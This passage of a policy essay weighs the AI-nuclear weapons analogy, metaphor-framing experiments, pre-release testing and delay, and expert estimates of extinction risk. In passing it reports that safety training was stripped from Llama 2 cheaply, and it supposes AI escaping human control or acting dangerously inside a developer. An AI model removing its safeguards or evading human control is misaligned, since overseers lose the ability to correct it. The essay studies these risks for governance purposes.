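It is harder to show that the comparison raises money. The Genesis Mission got little despite being compared to the Manhattan Project, while private investors, who have other reasons to invest, put in far more. It is just as hard to prove that alarm is a form of marketing. The comparison more plausibly helps with recruitment. Maas describes how the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric vehicles after General Motors cancelled its EV1. That phrase described something they could build. "Manhattan Project" suggests a deadline, brilliant colleagues and a place in history, so it is a much better recruiting slogan than "nuclear winter". Still, an engineer at Anthropic who reads Rhodes's book might equally decide to leave, as Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

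The comparison can also encourage a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use competition with China as an argument against regulation at home. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Cruz used no nuclear language, so the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. But the comparison raises the stakes, because a country that comes second to a decisive weapon could lose its independence, rather than just sales, as it would in electric cars. The scholars in Hatz's review mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because most uses of AI aren't weapons. Barnhart instead compares it to the space race, in which the superpowers competed largely for prestige.

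Finally, nuclear history makes ambitious treaties easier to propose. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate would have sounded far stranger without the IAEA as a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues have since proposed an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share the benefits with the rest. Baker argues that if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early, verification could become a problem that nuclear treaties have already handled. Getting states to agree may still be difficult. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from everyone else. They doubt that an AI agreement will have a similar basis until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would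 mean.

### One comparison, opposite policies

Suppose four officials agree that a new model is like an atomic bomb, but each wants a different policy and can cite real nuclear history to support it. The first believes that a rival will soon have such a model and that whoever builds one first will win, so she wants a government programme like the Manhattan Project. The second believes that both countries would be safer without it and that inspectors could count the chips, so he wants an agency like the IAEA. The third is most struck that a company owns the model, and wants to nationalise the company. The fourth expects an accident and wants licences.

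The officials draw the one belief they share, that the stakes are enormous, from the nuclear comparison. But the policy depends on how long a lead would last, whether inspection would work, and whom to trust, and the comparison doesn't settle those questions. An official who argues only that AI is like the bomb therefore leaves out most of the argument for a policy.

Opinion surveys show a similar split. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as risky also gave more support to military AI. Both results are correlations, so they don't show that frightening people would increase support for either policy. They do suggest that a campaigner who frightens people can't count on them to support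 the policy the campaigner wants. The prospects for a treaty look poor on this evidence, because respondents in the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, did not favour international rules in the seven-country survey.

### Beasts, viruses and crime

Experiments can test whether a metaphor changes the policies people prefer, and the best-known ones are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with identical statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of those who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read the virus version. The others mostly proposed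 social reform. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most.

A difference of 18 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations on the usual conversion, is large for a change of a few words. In a second experiment, with 253 people, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" had nearly the same effect, 71 percent against 54. Thinking of a synonym for either word before reading a neutral text had no effect.

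The metaphor's position may matter too. When it came in the first sentence, 40 percent of "beast" readers and 22 percent of "virus" readers chose to learn more about police or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the choice of metaphor made no difference. If that carries over to news about AI, a nuclear headline affects how people read everything below it, and a disclaimer several paragraphs down may come too late to undo the effect.

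*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a smaller difference when 939 people were given a list of measures to rank. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 42 percent ranked an enforcement measure best, compared with 31 percent of those who read the virus metaphor.

Other researchers then failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people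 towards enforcement whichever word the text used, apparently because of the subject rather than the metaphor.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that opinion about crime had shifted but the metaphors still had an influence. They also reclassified the answers in Steen and colleagues' data, and then found the effect there. That may have been a fair correction, but researchers who reclassify answers after seeing them have more chances to find an effect.

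Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 people. Their result is fragile because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and it disappeared when they included answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally.

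*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies, with 34,783 participants in total, that each compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who read the metaphor at about the 54th percentile of those who didn't. Metaphors changed beliefs (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10) and had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. These figures may be slightly too high, because studies in journals reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did.

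Metaphorical words had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for messages organised around a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a military campaign. "Digital nuclear weapons" is an example of metaphorical wording, while the theory of MAIM builds an argument on the idea of deterrence. Based on these averages, the theory should persuade its readers more than the phrase does, though far fewer people will read it.

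### Experiments on descriptions of AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came close to testing nuclear language directly. They analysed the answers 815 Americans gave before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations, some of which used humanlike language, saying that models "think" and "make decisions". The humanlike language made little or no difference to these readers' views on who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers, or whether AI is good for society.

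A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society. The data favoured a change over no change by about 147,000 to 1, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. They also became less confident in safety testing, though the evidence for this was weaker, at 37 to 1. Surprisingly, given what they had read, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI.

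The nuclear sentence was a tiny part of what participants read, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the questions themselves may account for some of the shift on that topic. Still, the contrast with the other groups fits the findings on crime and politics, where a text's claims about the world also seemed to affect readers more than its wording.

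Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of the nuclear comparison. Researchers could give people the same account of Mythos Preview with different opening sentences, one comparing it to a nuclear weapon, one comparing it to a power plant and one making no comparison, and then ask for their views on release, secrecy, funding and treaties. This would be simple to design, but it would need many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.11, researchers would need about 1,300 people for each version, and for an effect size of 0.04 they would need nearly 10,000.

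### From remark to result

Experiments measure the comparison's effects on readers within minutes, but people who use it hope to influence governments over years. The evidence for that longer-term influence is mostly that one event followed another, and the dates alone rule out some apparent effects. The six companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors, after Robinson's essay, but they did so under an accord that predates the essay. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when Krishnan called it a nuclear bomb.

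The Genesis Mission is a better candidate for a policy shaped by the comparison, because the president's order itself invokes the Manhattan Project. But the order could have had the same contents without that reference, since it includes no secret laboratory, state ownership or wartime budget that only the comparison could explain. The reference may mainly have helped win support for the programme.

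The nuclear precedent more clearly influenced OpenAI's 2023 proposal, whose particular design would have been much less likely without the IAEA. MAIM would hardly exist without the Cold War. Nuclear history has thus shaped proposals for AI much more visibly than it has shaped what governments have done.

Changes in public opinion are similarly hard to attribute to the comparison. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. The extinction statement came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was only weeks old at the start. The figure was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, so neither the DeepSeek scare nor "Manhattan Project 2" moved it noticeably. But Pew asks about daily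 life, and a person could be relaxed about AI in the office while fearing what it might do in a war.

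## Should a model release be treated as seriously as a nuclear event?

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Almost all such launches are tests of missiles that carry no nuclear warhead and land in the sea or on an empty range, but the other side could mistake one for an attack. So governments follow strict procedures even for some nuclear events that destroy nothing. A person can likewise want strict procedures for AI models without believing that a model is as destructive as a bomb.

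For a frontier model, comparable seriousness could mean these duties:

- Outside testing: people who don't work for the developer test the model before release, with enough time and access to find serious problems.
- Notice: the developer tells its government some weeks ahead what the model can do and who will get it.
- Power to delay: a public authority can postpone the release for a limited time, but has to give reasons, and the developer can appeal.
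- Secured weights: the developer protects the weights against theft from the day training ends.

Some company heads already ask for part of this. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for outside "embedded evaluators" at every frontier company and for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. The historian Niall Ferguson, who quotes the essay in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), considers the sudden agreement with it a bad sign. The power to delay a release is the most contentious measure, because it makes users wait and gives an official control over a company's main product.

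### Why release might deserve it

Releasing a model doesn't kill anyone directly. The main fear is that the model would help a small group do what only governments could do before, and the usual example is starting a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is about 70 times the highest estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. An engineered disease that killed a tenth as many people as COVID-19 did in those two years would still kill about seven times as many as both bombs.

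Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers that now stop terrorist groups. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons harmed almost nobody, partly because it grew a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A knowledgeable adviser might have caught the anthrax mistake. But the cult also struggled with practical laboratory work, which is harder to learn from text, so it's hard to say how much a model would have helped.

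Sceptics reply that only nuclear weapons have ever put humanity's survival at risk. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls global nuclear war the source of today's "imaginary catastrophes", and points out that a war with thousands of weapons would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The physical evidence is far better for nuclear weapons, but a global nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, has never happened. Its death toll is a projection from two bombings and many tests, and governments sensibly acted without waiting for a better measurement.

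The argument from irreversibility is stronger, though it applies mainly to open weights, which a developer can't recall. Removing their safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer can switch off a hosted model, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department got Fable 5 switched off in an evening. It makes sense, then, to require more before a developer publishes weights than before it offers a hosted model, and to worry about theft of the weights in both cases.

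Irreversibility also makes it riskier to wait for a disaster before writing rules. Congress waited until 1938 to require companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The year before, a company had sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed about a hundred people, many of them children. Inspectors tracked down nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made. They could not have done the same if it had published a recipe that worked in any kitchen.

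One objection to writing rules before a disaster is that lawmakers have to guess what the disaster will be. A law prompted by GPT-2 in 2019 would probably have targeted fake news. This is a good reason to prefer general duties, such as testing and notice, to bans on particular abilities.

In a March 2026 essay in Foreign Policy, Bhaskar Chakravorti, who chairs the Digital Planet research centre at Tufts University, argued that people should stop reflexively comparing AI with electrification or the Industrial Revolution and consider it alongside nuclear weapons. He put a high probability on an "AI doomsday" and drew on past crises that grew out of uncontrolled spending and a lack of purposeful direction. According to a summary in Libnanews (2026), he saw the events of that February as a single convergence of technological, economic, geopolitical and institutional risks. The summary says he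 likens AI to nuclear weapons in its systemic risks, its need for coordination, and its early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

Even the speculation has a precedent, since brokers in Salt Lake City sold penny shares in uranium mines during the 1950s boom. But most of Chakravorti's worries have little to do with any one release. Testing a model for three months won't stop investors from overspending on data centres or governments from quarrelling. His argument supports giving governments early notice, so they can coordinate, more than a power to hold models back.

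### The general-purpose objection

The most developed objection is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a weapon. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy. Nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most uses of AI will be commercial, and even armies will mostly use it for work such as analysing information and planning maintenance.

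Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, since smugglers move chips and rivals can eventually learn to make their own. They add that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position. They therefore think that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes time away from more practical work. They would rather upgrade existing institutions and use standards bodies as models, citing examples such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

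The FDA is a surprising choice, because its power to delay is much stronger than the one proposed above. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the agency has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective, which usually takes years of trials. Horowitz and Kahn may have been thinking more of the FDA's technical standards than of its veto. Either way, their argument weakens the case for trying to keep AI from other countries, but barely affects the case for testing a model before selling it.

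They also say that extra physics PhDs would help a country get weapons of mass destruction too, and that "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". Britain comes fairly close, since many foreign students need security clearance before starting postgraduate work in sensitive subjects. Training one physicist also takes many years, while a company can give millions of people a new model in a day.

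The objection that AI models gain value gradually is harder to answer. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, nobody can say which one should be the first to trigger the duties. The law often sets a threshold on a continuous scale, as with blood alcohol limits for drivers. But tests of dangerous abilities in AI are much less reliable than a breathalyser. A regulator would have to accept that its threshold will sometimes cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

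The general-purpose objection is strongest when it concerns what the public loses from a delay. A government that delays a bomb test deprives the public of nothing, but a delayed model might have found software flaws, helped with research or saved people a lot of tedious work. A delay may still be justified, but somebody has to weigh those lost benefits against the danger.

### Users, defences and slow damage

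The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the focus on models themselves. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI, like electricity and the internet, to change the world at the pace people and organisations adopt it. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish good uses from bad. The same persuasive email, for example, could serve a marketing campaign or a fraud. Email filters, banks and security teams have more of that context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into strengthening those defences.

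The record since Mythos Preview supports them so far. But defences improve at very different speeds. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within a day, while the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval for emergency use. When a defence takes that long, it matters more to keep the ability from attackers. The break-in at Hugging Face is another difficulty for their argument, because no malicious user was involved. Defenders also need to know what is coming, so anyone who accepts this argument has a good reason to want developers to give notice.

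Gibbons quotes a different objection from the Foreign Affairs article *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, which is that a public release has no nuclear counterpart. That is true, and it is a good reason not to copy nuclear rules word for word, but it isn't reassuring. States have no procedure for releasing nuclear weapons to the public because none would consider doing it. The lack of a precedent leaves open whether a release needs more or less care than a nuclear event.

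According to the CISAC essay that likens AI's harm to nuclear winter, equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. A check at release is poorly suited to catching slow damage. No laboratory test of one chatbot would have revealed what a decade of algorithmic feeds might do to politics, just as inspecting one car in 1920 would not have revealed smog.

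One reply is that nuclear winter would also begin with particular launches, so preventing the launches would prevent it. That reply holds for a model that enables a specific attack, but CISAC is right about disinformation and polarisation, whose effects regulators would need to keep measuring for years after release. The duties listed above would do little to reduce those harms, though they wouldn't obstruct policies that might.

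### What the experts' percentages mean

In their 2022 survey *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. The figure was 46 percent among women and 53 percent among members of underrepresented minorities.

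Because the statement used the word "plausible" rather than a probability, someone who put the chance at 2 percent could agree with it, as could someone who put it at 60 percent. Some respondents complained that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed to a milder one, so the 36 percent who agreed probably leaves out people who were seriously worried. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose how to build and use it.

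The survey may not represent the field well either. The results come from 327 researchers, about 5 percent of the 6,323 who had published enough to qualify. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, and 37 percent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Asking researchers for a number avoids the problem with "plausible", but their answers vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, giving different groups different questions. The 1,321 who estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential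 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

Another group in the 2023 survey estimated the chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent, twice as high. Logically, it can't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the survey's finding that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to something as bad as extinction. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore give very different impressions by quoting different figures from the same survey.

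Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question before the event began. Their median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' figure. The main reason is probably that people who go to an event about AI risk tend to be worried about it, although the audience also answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw a slightly different question.

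Individual estimates vary still more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9 percent and that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as below 0.01 percent, but warns that the well-known figures on its list don't all mean the same thing by "doom". The estimates from laboratory researchers that circulated in September 2026 can't sensibly be averaged either, because they differ in timeframe and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

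The definition of a catastrophe complicates estimates even for events short of extinction, which should be easier to judge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then reconsider. The panel thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of producing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in that period would be below 15 percent. The categories surely overlap, though, since one cyberattack could count under several of them.

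The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold, possibly without killing anyone, so the result doesn't mean that the experts expect millions of deaths.

The most useful comparison comes from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which people judged the risks of AI and nuclear war side by side. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and nuclear weapons 4 percent. Specialists in each risk gave 12 percent for AI and 8 percent for nuclear weapons. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from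 AI at only 0.38 percent, compared with the specialists' 3 percent. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and a good record of predicting events such as elections is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction.

In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent opinions would be.

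The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, which may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). However, repeated questioning would not correct the bias if worried experts were more likely to volunteer for the panel.

Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, objects to the percentages on principle. He argues that the odds of extinction can't be calculated like those of a lottery, because there is no set of past extinctions to calculate them from. He accepts the numbers as statements of personal confidence but rejects the "illusion of precision". His objection seems right, and it also applies to estimates of the chance of a large nuclear war.

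The surveys are also limited as a guide to release policy because none of their questions were about a release. The questions covered AI in general, sometimes over a century. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might think the dangerous moment comes inside the company, weeks before any customer sees the model.

### One release, with numbers

Suppose a developer is ready to release a model and a regulator is considering a three-month delay. All the numbers that follow are invented, except where they come from the surveys. The expected loss from the release is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths:

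| Chance that this release causes the disaster | 1,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths | 10 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 80 million |

The second column of deaths is close to the highest estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the third represents the death toll of a severe pandemic, and the last is nearly everyone alive.

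The delay also has a cost. Users can keep using the old model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's added value. If that would be $40 billion a year, a three-month delay would cost them $10 billion. American agencies use values of about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. At that value, the loss is equivalent to 1,000 lives.

A delay also won't remove all of the danger. If three months of testing and repairs would prevent one disaster in ten, the expected loss has to exceed 10,000 lives for the delay to be worthwhile. Only three entries in the table exceed that: a severe pandemic at 1 in 100, and extinction at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

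The decision therefore depends mostly on the possible death toll. A regulator who thinks the worst case is another Hiroshima and Nagasaki should allow the release even if the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, because a delay would save 200 lives on average but lose the equivalent of 1,000. But if the regulator thinks the release could kill everyone, they should delay it when the chance of that is more than about 1 in 800,000.

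The surveys can give a rough idea of which side of that line people are on. If the AI researchers' median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction is spread evenly over 1,000 major releases, each release has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing it. A delay would then save 40,000 lives on average, 40 times the number lost by waiting. Using the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it would save about 3,000, which is still enough to justify the delay. Using LeCun's figure of at most 0.01 percent, it would save no more than 80, which isn't enough. People who disagree about delaying a model may therefore disagree almost entirely about the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

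Changing the cost of the delay has less effect. If it were ten times as high, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would still justify waiting, and waiting would exactly break even for a 1 in 100 chance of the pandemic. Only an enormous cost would change the answer on extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if the delay postponed by three months a medical advance that prevents 1 percent of deaths, 150,000 more people would die. That is more than the delay would save if the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000. But new treatments spend years in clinical trials, and researchers would still have the old model, so a three-month wait is unlikely to delay medical advances by anywhere near three months.

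Whether a delay would prevent a disaster matters much more than how many people the disaster could kill, because the delay might have no effect. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the following week, or if the main danger is an agent running inside the company, holding back this release may prevent no disasters, and then no potential death toll, however large, would justify the delay.

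If each delay prevented a tenth of the remaining disasters, the researchers' 5 percent figure would also justify 36 delays in a row, or nine years, before the cost of another exceeded its benefit. In reality, later delays would prevent less, because testers find the easiest problems first and eventually run out of useful things to try. A regulator should therefore have to name the tests or repairs each delay is for, and allow the release once they are finished.
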